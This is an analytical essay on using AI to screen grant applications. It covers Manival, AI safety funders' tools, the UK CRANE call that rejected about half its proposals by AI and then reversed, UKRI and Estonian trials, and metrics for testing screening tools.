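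Other funders do receive many applications. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 for the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants, so shortlisting eliminated about seven in eight applicants, and most of the rest won funding. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports 42 grants from 654 applications to the blog's own grants programme. Some good ideas missed out because the evaluators couldn't examine them in enough depth.

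Several funds in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, reject most applications. Over their last 1,000 applications each, the Animal Welfare Fund desk-rejected 65.8%, the EA Infrastructure Fund 65.0% and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which mainly supported AI safety, 61.1%. The LTFF approved only 30 of its 1,000, whereas between January 2022 and April 2023 it had recommended more than 300 grants from just over 1,000 applications. Because the approval rate fell so much, a tool tested on the older applications would have much lower precision on the newer ones.

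Desk rejections may take up less time than these percentages suggest. The Animal Welfare Fund says that about 95% of its desk rejections are out of scope, such as requests from pet shelters. If staff need two minutes to reject an application and three hours to examine one closely, then for every 1,000 applications, the 658 desk rejections would take 22 hours and the other 342 applications would take 1,026. Automating every desk rejection would save 22 hours, while making close examination 10% faster would save about 103. These times are guesses, but a funder can easily measure its own. One reader suggested that the fund add a question to its form asking applicants to confirm their topic, which might also remove many irrelevant applications without AI.

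The LTFF's outgoing head doubts that evaluators' hours are the main limit. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, EA Funds' announcement of the fund's closure in August 2026, the head argues that the ability to notice important ideas that others underrate is scarcer. Full-time grantmakers find this hard because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. A tool that only saves reading time wouldn't solve that problem, although staff could use the saved hours to learn more about the field.

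### How Manival rates a project

Manifund runs a website where people post projects and donors fund them. In June 2025, Lydia Nottingham and two colleagues introduced Manival, an AI grant evaluator they had built there in a couple of weeks. As Nottingham (2025), in *Announcing Manival*, describes it, the tool works in three steps:

1. The user chooses the criteria, such as the leaders' expertise or the strength of the project's theory of change (its explanation of how the work would lead to the intended result).
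2. For each criterion, Perplexity Sonar, a language model with web search, looks for information and returns a score with reasons.
3. Claude Opus reads these scores and reasons and produces an overall evaluation, with a rating from 0 to 10.

A set of criteria and instructions is called a configuration, and users can have AI draft one. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, cares most about the team. Nottingham wanted her configuration to account for what else the team could do with its time, since a grant achieves less if it draws people away from equally useful work.

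Separate scores make it easier to find the source of a low rating. But because a language model combines them, a user can't tell exactly how much each one counts. A weighted average would be easier to check:

rating = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each *s* is a score, each *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the team has a weight of 0.4, correcting its score from 2 to 8 raises the rating by 2.4 points. The disadvantage is that the formula counts every score even when one fact, such as the project having already finished, makes the others irrelevant.

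The rating also doesn't measure value for money, so a $10,000 project and a $1 million project can both get an 8. Nottingham mentions a future version that would estimate the size of a project's impact.

Manival can also imitate a particular grantmaker. Nottingham's example is a simulation of Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk. Nottingham also warns that simulated scores may differ from what the person thinks. Many funding decisions depend on private references and past dealings with the applicant, which a simulation based on public writing would miss. The person's name could also make users trust the simulation more.

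Nottingham expected most of the tool's value to come from finding promising projects for people to look into, and didn't want users to defer to it. This use is fairly safe because a project with a low rating stays on the website, where donors can still find it.

### Information that the tool missed

A commenter called tlevin tried Manival on an applicant they knew and was surprised by the low score. Using Chen's configuration, they found that the project had lost many points because the tool had no information about the team's background, although the applicant had provided plenty.

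We can't tell from one case how often this happens, or from the comment whether the search failed or the final model didn't use its results. But this kind of mistake is serious because a reader who didn't know the applicant would probably have accepted the explanation. Thorne and colleagues found the reverse problem when they deleted evidence of a team's skills from proposals and most AI reviews didn't detect the omission.

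A tool can reduce the harm by reporting "not found" instead of giving a low score. Staff can then check the application or ask the applicant. This matters especially when scores come from web searches, since people starting their first project often have little about them online. If a lack of search results lowered their ability scores, the tool would favour people who are already well known.

### Why other funders said no

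The same commenter asked how Manival would deal with adverse selection. In grantmaking, this means that the projects still looking for money may be worse than they appear, because better-informed funders have already turned them down.

Suppose 100 projects look equally good from the outside, but only 50 are good. A funder with private information supports 40 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones. Of the 50 projects left, only 10 are good, so a new donor's chance of picking a good one drops from 50% to 20%. If the first funder had looked at only half of the projects and judged them equally well, the chance would be 40%. The new donor's risk of picking a bad project therefore depends on how many projects other funders have seen.

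*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) gives anonymised cases from the LTFF. One applicant had received an earlier research grant, produced no results and given no explanation. Another presented a common line of inquiry as new, which the fund discovered by asking a scientist in a neighbouring field. Some private donors had funded projects that the LTFF had already rejected, because they were confident it would fund them. Linch also describes the opposite mistake, in which another funder supported an applicant about whom there had been worries, and the feared problems did not occur.

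Chen replied to tlevin that a user could have Manival search for warning signs, such as Open Philanthropy having funded an organisation two years ago but declined to fund it now. He considered adverse selection a minor problem compared with the shortage of great projects, though he wasn't very sure. Tlevin agreed that it was generally a smaller problem but thought it deserved attention, especially for large grants, risky projects and organisations that had existed for some time. They advised donors giving $100,000 or more to consult professional grantmakers as well.

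A web search is of limited help because funders publish the grants they make much more often than the ones they refuse. A missing renewal is also easy to misread. According to Coefficient Giving, good organisations may lack money because they want a wider range of donors, or because its staff haven't had time to investigate them again. A model that treated every missing renewal as a rejection would therefore penalise some good organisations.

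Funders could give a shared tool their private notes instead. This would help a new donor avoid people who had broken earlier agreements, but it could spread one funder's mistake to all the others. Linch gives a similar reason for not publishing rejections, which is that one funder's highly subjective decision could influence many others. Independent funders are useful partly because one may support a good project that another has misjudged.

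### What became of Manival

Nottingham and her colleagues wrote down their criteria and applied them themselves to see whether Manival would reproduce their taste. They planned to adjust its configurations over the following week to match their own thinking as closely as possible. Manifund doesn't seem to have published the results of this comparison or any later test of the tool.

In September 2025, Manifund's newsletter, *The Fox Says*, published a study of how cost-effective AI safety YouTube channels are. Marcus Abramovitch multiplied each video's views by its length and by the average share watched, which he assumed was a third where he had no better figure. Under that assumption, 100,000 views of a ten-minute video count as about 330,000 minutes of viewing. He compared each channel's total with its costs, and then planned to adjust for quality. This method measures a much narrower kind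 of success than Manival's ratings, but readers can check every step and change the assumptions.

Manifund has also used AI to assess its past grants. Its regranting programme gives individuals budgets to award as they see fit. In its 2026 fundraising appeal for the programme, Manifund said it had asked Claude Cowork, an AI agent from Anthropic, to rank past regrants by how well they had turned out. Staff thought the agent did a pretty good job, and included its top five choices and its eighth in their own list of successes.

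This is the closest Manifund has come to comparing an AI ranking with its own, but it isn't evidence that AI can select projects, because the agent could use what had happened since the grants were made and a funder has to choose beforehand. There is also no indication in the appeal that staff wrote their list before seeing the agent's, so they may have agreed with it partly out of deference. To test selection, Manifund could run Manival on new applications, hide the ratings until people had decided, and then compare the ratings with the decisions.

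### Research help at Coefficient Giving

*How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster, 2026) describes several tools that staff at Coefficient Giving have built. Abhi Kumar, who works on farm animal welfare, made Grant Copilot, an add-on for Claude that can run many AI agents at once to collect information about a possible grant. It can then draft a write-up and help the grantmaker prepare for their team leader's review. The grantmaker remains responsible for the important decisions.

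Dylan Matthews built a web app that turns a grant idea into a back-of-the-envelope calculation of its cost-effectiveness. These calculations usually take a lot of manual work. The app produces a first version, which a grant investigator has to review.

That review is essential because errors multiply. Suppose an estimate is the product of four guesses: how many people a project reaches, how many of them change what they do, how much good each change does, and the chance that the project succeeds. If each guess is typically wrong by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about nine. If all four guesses are too high by a factor of three, the result is 81 times too high. A tidy spreadsheet can make the estimate look more certain than it is, but it also lets staff see which guess they should check first.

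Neither tool rejects applications, which makes mistakes easier to catch because someone is still investigating the grant and may notice a wrong figure. But help with research can affect decisions too. In the Portuguese business programme, reviewers' final summaries were almost identical to the AI drafts they had seen, and a draft write-up of a grant could influence reviewers in the same way.

Damon Binder, a biosecurity researcher at the funder, estimates, without a controlled comparison, that he works five to ten times faster with teams of AI agents. But Webster warns that AI can make people feel faster when they are only producing more text. It sometimes invents facts or lacks important context, and it can make a task take longer.

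### A public database and a tool for applicants

In 2026, a small team launched grantmaking.ai, a public database of people and organisations seeking money for AI safety. Its first funding round offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. People review the applications, and Manifund, which distributes the money, lists Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch as reviewers. Leech was looking for critiques and "weird maybe-cool ideas", among other things. The developers hope AI will later sort incoming applications, and they are building the database partly to make this possible.

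The database could help with two of Manival's problems. Applicants can correct their own profiles, so a tool would depend less on a web search for the team's background. They can also record where else they have applied, so a new donor would know which funders to ask about adverse selection, though applicants have little reason to disclose their rejections.

Most of each application is public, and anyone can comment. One reader worried that the first comments or familiar names would sway reviewers, and suggested collecting reviewers' initial views privately. The developers had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided not to in the first round. If they add AI ratings later, they will also have to decide when to show them to reviewers.

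Graev gives applicants feedback on a draft before they submit it, covering the theory of change, the cost-effectiveness estimate and the budget. Its "Red Team Attack" looks for weaknesses in the argument. The developer built Graev mainly for capable first-time applicants, especially in poorer countries, who may not know the terms that effective altruist funders use. More than 100 people tried an early version within five days.

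The developer hopes that Graev will also reduce funders' work by improving the proposals they receive, which it could do by helping applicants find real gaps in their plans. But a better theory of change won't make a pet shelter eligible for a fund that doesn't support pet shelters, so Graev would prevent few of the Animal Welfare Fund's desk rejections unless it told applicants not to apply. It could also add work if weak proposals became harder to recognise. The number of users shows that applicants want help, but not whether the help makes them more successful.

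None of these tools rejects applications to an AI safety fund. Anthropic's test with pairs of AI safety proposals doesn't show how many good applications a model would wrongly reject if it screened every application in a funding round.

### A relevance screen for transformative AI

In August 2026, EA Funds replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, whose published scope is clear enough to show how a relevance screen might work. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes early-stage grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, to individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects. Most aim to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI through technical research, policy, forecasting, advocacy or training. A minority may address other consequences, such as the possibility that AI systems become sentient. The fund supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where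 they overlap with AI.

The screen below is an illustration, not the fund's own procedure. A model would read the whole application, write a short reason that refers to the text, and then choose one answer:

- **In:** The project mainly aims to reduce a risk from transformative AI, address another of its consequences, or support people who do such work.
- **Out:** The project clearly has a different main aim. Using AI as a tool doesn't change this.
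- **Unsure:** The application doesn't make the aim clear, or the fund's published scope doesn't settle the case.

These are four invented proposals, with the answers that the rules give when a person applies them:

| Proposal | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test sewage from airports for new viruses | Out | This is ordinary biosecurity, with no AI involved |
| Test whether chatbots' safeguards stop users from getting help to make dangerous viruses | In | AI is the source of the risk |
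| Audit an AI system that decides which X-rays a hospital's doctors read first | Unsure | The aim could be safer care in one hospital or a way to audit more advanced AI |
| Spend six months "solving alignment", with no plan or previous work | In | Alignment, or getting AI to do what people intend, is central to the fund's purpose |

A keyword search for "AI" would reject the sewage project and keep the hospital audit, but it couldn't distinguish the audit from the work on chatbots. A search for "virus" would treat the two biosecurity projects alike. The screen sorts projects by aim because the failures in India and at the US humanities endowment showed how easily a tool can sort by subject or stray words.

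The sewage project becomes harder to classify if its team plans to use machine learning to recognise new viruses. Under the rule about tools, it would probably be "out", but the fund says it supports work where biosecurity and AI intersect, which could include AI for detecting outbreaks. The screen should return "unsure" until the fund's staff decide and add a rule. Each such decision also makes the scope clearer to applicants.

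For the hospital audit, staff could ask which part of the work would show that the method works on more advanced systems. If they only ask whether it is meant to, applicants will be tempted to say yes. The project is probably in scope if the plan includes tests on several general-purpose models, but it probably belongs with a medical funder if every test involves the hospital's X-rays.

A screening model shouldn't automatically reject a large request. EA Funds states that grants rarely exceed $300,000, which leaves room for exceptions. It could note the amount for staff instead.

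The model should judge a project's promise separately from its relevance. The alignment proposal passes the relevance screen although it looks very weak, and the sewage project fails although it might be excellent. If the model were asked only whether the fund should consider each project, it might reject the first and keep the second, and staff couldn't tell whether it had misapplied the scope or was judging quality. With separate answers, staff can turn down the alignment proposal as weak and suggest a biosecurity funder to the sewage team.

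People could judge promise themselves, or a model could do it in a separate request. To roughly check such a model, the fund could have it rate examples that the Long-Term Future Fund published of grants at or just below its funding threshold, with names and other details fictionalised. If the model rated them all as outstanding or hopeless, its ratings would clearly differ from the Long-Term Future Fund's judgement. But a current model may have been trained on the examples, and the new fund might also disagree with the Long-Term Future Fund.

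The same difficulty affects the LTFF's other past decisions. EA Funds gave the new fund a different name partly because the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it won't rely on its evaluation of the LTFF when assessing the new fund, because the team and scope have changed. A backtest on LTFF decisions would measure how well a tool agrees with the people who used to run that fund, not with those who run its replacement.

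### Written criteria or judgement

A funder has to write down what it wants before it can instruct a model. AI safety funders have argued about whether to do this even for human reviewers.

In 2025, the head of a Washington advocacy group argued for formal criteria after several of these funders had turned the group down. This critic had spent five years running funding competitions for homelessness services, in which applications earned points under written rules. For example, a programme could get up to eight points for providing as many homes as it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. By contrast, the critic found that large AI safety funders applied no formal criteria to most applications for policy work. Their rejection letters contained no scores and few specific reasons.

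The critic argues that people who rely on overall impressions may favour familiar kinds of work without noticing. Many AI safety grantmakers have a background in research, so they may find research proposals more convincing than political advocacy. Awarding points would make such a preference visible and let applicants know what to aim for. Funders could still overrule the total if they explained why.

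This argument comes from a rejected applicant, who has an interest in making it, but it could still be right. One LTFF manager told the critic that no well-functioning fund has formal criteria. That is too strong, since UK research councils publish theirs and MIT Solve screens applications with five set questions. The LTFF itself had fund managers score applications from -5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point. The critic objects that this only turns a general impression into a number.

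However, the comparison with homelessness services is imperfect because an existing programme has results to count, while a new AI safety project usually has only a plan. Another objection is that applicants will aim for whatever earns points. If a funder counts meetings with politicians, advocates can arrange many useless ones. The critic would add points for the quality of the meetings, but someone would then have to judge it.

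Written criteria also don't guarantee agreement. Reviewers for the UK research councils had published criteria in 2023, but their scores correlated at only 0.24. The criteria left plenty of room for personal judgement, but nobody tested the same reviewers without them, so they may have improved agreement.

One LTFF manager had suggested estimating cost-effectiveness by counting the "micro-dooms" a project would prevent, each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 100 of them. The manager later concluded that such estimates are very hard to get right and that funders mostly have to rely on qualitative judgement. The critic replied that even a rough figure could show whether one grant was ten times as good as another. This would work if the errors were smaller than the differences between projects, but a few bad guesses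 can easily produce a tenfold error.

Lightcone Commons, a new platform that took over many LTFF applications, lets donors choose whose judgement to rely on instead of setting criteria for evaluators. EA Funds explains that evaluators rank projects and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. An algorithm combines these choices, and donors who want to fund the same project share the cost. Evaluators don't need to agree on criteria, so someone with unusual taste can still direct money if a donor trusts them. Donors in such a system could give an AI evaluator a small weight, which would limit the effect of its mistakes.

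Written criteria matter more for a model than for people, because an experienced grantmaker already has some idea of what the funder wants, while a model without criteria will rely on preferences from its training. But publishing the full prompt would make the screening tool easier to exploit, especially if applicants can test their drafts on it. Nottingham suggested letting applicants run proposals through Manival to find out what needed clarifying. That would help honest applicants explain their work, but others could use it to revise a weak proposal until its score rose.

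### Bets on unlikely successes

EA Funds says in its announcement of the Transformative AI Fund that it expects most grants to achieve little and a few to make up for the rest. Ranking projects by their average score can miss those few. Suppose one project scores 6 on each of a funder's five criteria and another scores 10, 9, 3, 3 and 3. The first has the higher average, 6 compared with 5.6, but the second may have the better chance of an extraordinary result.

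Manifund cites Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, as a successful bet. Manifund's regrantors gave it $143,000 in 2023 to get started. After merging with Resolution, it received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that its early support would now be worth $7.6 million, or 53 times the original amount. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting in total.

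The example shows that a small early grant can be followed by rapid growth. But the calculation measures Timaeus's value by the money it later raised, not by any reduction in AI risk, and another funder might have supported it anyway. Manifund also picked the example after seeing how it turned out, so it doesn't show that anyone could have recognised Timaeus in advance.

In the discussion of Linch's post, Chen argued that funders should worry more about missing a great project than about funding a bad one. Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad AI safety grant can do harm, for example by paying for aggressive outreach that turns people against the cause.

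Chen answered with two imaginary sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth 1,000 points, four do 100 points of harm each, and the rest have no effect, so funding all 100 gains 600 points. In the second, two projects are worth 1,000 points each, but three do 1,000 points of harm each, so funding all 100 loses 1,000 points.

Suppose a careful screen removes every harmful project but has only a 50% chance of keeping each great one. On average, it would gain 500 points from the first set, which is worse than funding everything, and 1,000 points from the second, which is much better. These totals don't include the cost of the grants. A funder that can afford only ten of the 100 projects still needs a way to choose, even from the first set.

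Chen's intuition is that the best projects do much more good than the worst ones do harm. If he is right, a funder should use early screening mainly to look for possible harm, and should not reject projects just because they seem unlikely to work. A model could notice some dangers in an application, such as a plan to publish hazardous information. But many of the warning signs in Linch's examples, such as a breach of contract or credible evidence of faked data, concern past conduct that an application is unlikely to mention.

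## CRANE: the UK call that rejected half its applications by AI

With the tools that AI safety funders have tried so far, people still decide which applications to reject. But in 2026 a British research network used AI to reject about half the applications to a funding call before anyone had read them. Academics protested, and ten days after the first news report the network agreed to review every application again.

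### A small call on a tight timetable

Oxford University's computer science department leads CRANE, the Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment. The EPSRC is funding the network with £6 million, according to Oxford University's *New UKRI-funded network to bolster UK’s cyber security research ecosystem* (2024). CRANE awards some of this money as grants.

In June 2026 CRANE invited proposals for pilot projects on the security of AI, robots and other systems that act with some independence. CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems* gives a budget of about £580,000, enough for 11 projects at the maximum of £50,000 each, or 58 at £10,000, the smallest size it suggested.

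The rules that CRANE (2026) set out in its call document already limited the amount of reading. Each member could lead only one proposal and be named on two. Proposals could be no longer than 1,500 to 4,000 words, depending on the sum requested. Reviewers, whom CRANE planned to recruit from its own members, would judge the following seven criteria:

- fit to the call
- research quality and novelty
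- importance of the threat
- deliverability
- outputs and legacy
- value for money
- responsible research

A panel would then rank the applications. CRANE had six weeks for all this, from the 31 July deadline to the planned announcement on 11 September.

Applicants also had to send a short expression of interest by 13 July, 18 days before the proposal deadline. CRANE therefore knew by then the maximum number of proposals it could receive. If that was too many for its reviewers, it had some time to recruit more or to warn applicants that AI might reject their proposals.

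### What CRANE told applicants

CRANE did announce that it might use AI. At a webinar in June, CRANE (2026) showed a slide that read "We may use AI tools in our evaluation – subject to institutional limitations". It wrote in the call document that AI might help with "initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that the panel would make the final ranking decisions.

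Most applicants would probably have taken this to mean that AI would assist the reviewers. CRANE didn't name a tool, explain what it would look for, or say that AI might reject a proposal by itself. It also wrote that reviewers and panel members would assess applications, and that the panel would identify unfundable ones. In CRANE's defence, an early rejection is a kind of initial assessment, and the panel could still rank the rest, but applicants shouldn't have to work that out from a single sentence.

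Clear notice would have let applicants decide whether to apply and whether to leave out sensitive details. The "la Caixa" Foundation, by contrast, explains its screen in the rules and lets applicants opt out.

CRANE invited research on how to avoid automation bias (much the same thing as deference) and maintain "meaningful human control" when people work with AI, among other topics. Some applicants were therefore likely to be experts on the problem that the screening raised.

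### The reversal

Times Higher Education reported the AI rejections on 25 September. Its *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported on 5 October that CRANE would reassess all the applications. Academics had also criticised UKRI, the EPSRC's parent body. CRANE doesn't appear to have announced the results of the new review by early December.

It made sense to review all the applications, not just the rejected half, because they compete for the same money, and funding a restored proposal means another gets less or nothing. But the new review takes time. Under the original timetable, projects could last nine months and had to end by June 2027. A project that starts in January would have six months at most, unless CRANE moves the end date.

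The second review could also show how well the tool screened proposals. If the new reviewers don't know which proposals the AI rejected, CRANE can count how many of the rejected proposals they would fund. This evidence would be valuable because funders rarely send rejected applications to full review.

### Was the tool accurate enough?

A funder needs a much more accurate tool to reject half its applications than to reject only the worst few. Scores from the best model that Thelwall and colleagues tested on UK applications had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. The table shows what would happen if a council used such scores to reject half its applications, assuming all scores follow bell curves.

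| Basis for rejecting half | Share of the reviewers' top fifth lost |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50% |
| The model's scores | 35% |
| One extra human reviewer's scores | 31% |
| A tool as good as noise in the reviewers' scores allows | 10% |

CRANE's tool may have been better than this model, and rejecting half the proposals doesn't show how well it chose them. But even an excellent tool would have rejected some of the proposals that reviewers liked best. A single human reviewer would have done only slightly better than the model, so the figures are an argument against rejecting half of all applications on any one opinion.

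CRANE also had little evidence on how accurately language models score grant applications. Thelwall and colleagues knew of no published research on this for recent applications before their own study, which they posted on 21 September, ten days after CRANE had planned to announce its decisions. This was the main call of CRANE's first phase, so CRANE probably had few old applications of its own for a backtest.

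### Are small grants worth experts' time?

The best argument for automated rejection here is that the grants were small. If three reviewers spend two hours each on a proposal and one proposal in five wins, each grant takes 30 hours of reviewing. At £50 an hour, that is £1,500, or 15% of a £10,000 grant but 3% of a £50,000 one. These figures are guesses, but they show why a funder might want a lighter process for its smallest awards.

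A lighter process can still include a person. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 16 minutes for a proposal of 4,000 words, the longest that CRANE allowed. If CRANE had received 100 proposals and the AI had rejected 50, one person could have read all the rejected proposals in less than 14 hours.

A quick check like this might not have made the decisions much more accurate. In the "la Caixa" trial, the human readers didn't rescue any proposal that went on to win. But a reader would notice if the tool had received a garbled file or misunderstood the project, and could explain the decision. For the smallest grants, CRANE could also have used a lottery, which would at least have given every eligible applicant the same chance.

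### Confidential ideas

Applicants worry that an AI company might keep their unpublished ideas or use them to train a model. In cybersecurity, a leak could do wider harm, because a proposal may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. CRANE had asked applicants to identify security sensitivities and research that others could misuse, so some proposals may have contained this kind of information.

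CRANE had promised to use AI only in ways consistent with its duty of confidentiality, and to share proposals only with its management team and peer reviewers. Whether it kept the second promise depends on whether the model ran on the university's computers or a company's. The funder has defended its data security, according to a Research Professional headline listed by the University of Sheffield.

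British funders treat their own use of AI differently from their reviewers' use. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lets reviewers and panel members use generative AI only to polish the language of their reviews. Under this policy, entering any part of an application into a generative AI tool breaches confidentiality. In Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, a group of research funders set the same limit for reviewers. However, they reserve the right to process applications themselves with business versions of AI tools, after checking that the tools are secure. They say they don't use generative AI to make funding decisions.

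The distinction is reasonable, since a funder can negotiate a contract with the provider and a reviewer with a personal chatbot account usually can't. But CRANE's position is unclear, because UKRI wrote its policy for its own funding opportunities and CRANE is a network that distributes UKRI's money. CRANE had promised to follow norms of confidentiality and process "broadly consistent with EPSRC practice", and EPSRC reviewers are not allowed to use AI to evaluate proposals. UKRI could settle this by stating in the terms of its grants to networks whether they may use AI to reject applications.

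### Nobody to answer and no appeal

Under CRANE's rules, reviewers are accountable for their reviews. A proposal that AI rejects by itself has no reviewer, so nobody is accountable for that judgement. Mari Moora of the University of Tartu made a similar point about the planned test in Estonia, telling ERR News that human experts, unlike an AI tool, have to declare conflicts of interest and risk their reputations if they behave badly.

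One reply is that peer review isn't very accountable either. Applicants usually don't know who their reviewers are, and some reviews are poor. A reader commenting on Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* complained of reviews that gave "hallucinatory reasons not to fund grants", and blamed them on incompetence or careless use of AI. Still, the funder knows who wrote a bad review and can stop asking that person for reviews.

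The people who choose a tool can also take responsibility for it. The judge in the US humanities case decided that the government had to do so. At CRANE, those people would be the network's leaders. The network also has an independent steering group that includes an EPSRC manager, but the group may not have known about the rejections in advance. A funder could avoid doubt about who is responsible by having a named person approve the tool, the cut-off and the final list of rejections.

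CRANE's call document includes no appeal procedure and doesn't promise feedback. That isn't unusual for a small call, and many larger funders accept appeals only over factual or procedural errors. But such limits are easier to defend after several experts have read a proposal. CRANE's applicants got their second review because of a public outcry. Applicants can't count on one if a less prominent funder rejects them, or if they never learn that AI was involved.

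Letting rejected applicants ask for a human reading would take little time. If all 50 in the example above asked, the readings would take the same 14 hours, and if only ten did, they would take less than three. However, confident and experienced applicants may be more likely to ask, so checking every rejection is fairer.

### The law on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent. Even then, they can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

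The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but loosened this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, UK organisations have generally been allowed to make such decisions without consent, unless the decisions rely on especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Organisations must still tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and get a human to intervene. CRANE opened its call in June, so the newer rule is relevant.

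This law could well cover some of CRANE's rejections. Proposals had to include the researchers' track records, which are personal data, and CRANE's assessment included the team. Under the UK rule, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. If the panel only approved a list of rejections without opening the proposals, its involvement would hardly be meaningful.

It is less clear whether the decisions were significant enough. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. CRANE allowed early-career researchers to request their own salaries, and for someone whose contract is about to end, losing that chance is much like being turned down for a job. A professor who misses out on £10,000 for a side project has a much weaker case. CRANE's organisers could also argue that they were judging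 projects rather than people, and that their agreements are with universities.

If the law did apply, the new review would provide the required human intervention, but CRANE should have offered it from the start. In its call document, CRANE said it would handle personal data in line with the GDPR but didn't mention a right to contest an automated decision.

Funders in the EU can't avoid the rule just by having a person sign off on the tool's output. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score calculated by an agency for a bank is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, an AI score for a grant application could count as a decision if a panel nearly always follows it. In 2025 the court added that people affected by automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. A funder would struggle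 to provide this if it didn't know why its model had rejected a proposal.

### UKRI's plans

UKRI had announced its own reforms earlier in September, before the news about CRANE. It wants to at least halve the time it takes to process grants by 2031, and is introducing eight measures from October 2026 to help. Two of them concern the same tasks as CRANE's tool, but UKRI is more cautious. In its planned test of triage, staff will make the desk rejections and AI will judge only past applications.

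Having staff reject applications makes someone accountable for each decision, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Staff may know less about the subject than reviewers do, and even a single reviewer's opinion is a poor basis for rejecting half of all applications. Staff-led rejection should work better if staff reject only the clearest cases. UKRI is working on desk rejection with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland, and this work could show whether different funders' staff get similar results.

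UKRI had also paid for research on AI triage before CRANE opened its call. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a year-long project with the universities of Sheffield and Salford that uses funded and unfunded UKRI applications. The researchers planned to test AI in four roles: filtering out weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining other people's reviews, and scoring individual criteria such as originality. They aimed to give funders a blueprint by October 2026, which was a few weeks too late for CRANE to use.

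Some of UKRI's other measures would reduce the need for automated rejection. It plans to make more use of distributed peer review, in which the applicants to a call review one another's proposals. If every applicant reviews five, each proposal gets five reviews, however many people apply. Applicants might mark down their rivals, but the funder can reduce this risk by giving them proposals they aren't competing with. Distributed review might have suited CRANE, which already allowed its reviewers to apply.

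UKRI will also limit applications to some calls, often by capping how many each university can submit. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, notes that universities then have to do the selecting and may be less experienced at it than funders. Triage still happens, but outsiders can't easily see it. A university could use AI to pick its candidates, and the researchers it turned down might never find out.

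Another measure is to make larger and longer awards for government priorities. Chris McDonald, the UK's science minister, has called funding competitions a "value-destroying activity", and fewer, larger grants would mean fewer competitions. But as Salmon points out, each decision would then matter more, so there would be less excuse for saving on expert review. Hetan Shah, the head of the British Academy, objected that bigger grants aren't always better in the humanities and social sciences.

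### The Estonian test

The Estonian Research Council has also started with old applications. According to ERR News, it is comparing AI assessments with the evaluations human experts had already given. No applicant can lose a grant because of the test, so most of the objections to CRANE's screening don't apply yet.

Moora still had several complaints when the council wrote to the University of Tartu about its plans. The letter didn't make clear whether this was a research study or a step towards changing the procedure, what exactly the AI would do, or how the council would judge the results. She also wanted to know whether outside companies would process the data, and asked the council to check how AI treats different fields, methods and unconventional ideas.

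Kristiina Tõnnisson, the council's director, replied that the test was meant to answer these questions. The council uses a project only if its leader asked the team whether anyone objected and nobody did. It had considered building its own system, but found that tools made specifically for Estonia performed much worse than large language models, so it runs large models in closed environments. This partly addresses the question about data, although a closed environment can still belong to an outside company.

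Tõnnisson hopes to learn which criteria AI struggles with and when its summaries are good, and expects the first conclusions before Christmas 2026. It would help if the council published its standard for success before it sees the results. Otherwise the council could treat almost any level of agreement with the experts as encouraging.

Moora also fears that researchers will start to write for the algorithm instead of explaining their ideas to experts, and that this could eventually influence which subjects they study. A test on old applications can't show whether this will happen, because those applicants didn't know that AI would assess their proposals. The council would see the effect only after telling applicants that AI would help decide who gets funded.

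## How to test a screening tool against a funder's own judgement

Testing a tool on old applications, as the Estonian Research Council is doing, is a sensible start. But a funder can easily misread the results, because a poor tool can score well when few applications deserve funding.

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and would fund 30 if its experts read them all. This 3% rate matches the Long-Term Future Fund's recent approval rate. A screening tool rejects 600 applications and leaves 400 for the experts.

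### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are worth funding, and the tool rejects 600 applications, including 3 of those 30. The other 597 rejections, or 99.5%, are right. But if the funder rejected 600 applications at random, 97% of its rejections would be right on average.

| | Tool | Random rejection | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications rejected | 600 | 600 | 1,000 |
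| Worth funding but rejected | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 99.5% | 97% | 97% |
| Accuracy over all applications | 62% | 59% | 97% |
| Recall | 90% | 40% | 0% |

Only recall shows how much better the tool is than chance. The funder can also compare the 597 reviews the tool saves with the 3 good applications it loses. The tool is worth using if losing a good application is less than 199 times as bad as doing an unnecessary review. If a full review costs £300, the tool is worth using when the funder values the loss of a good application at less than about £60,000.

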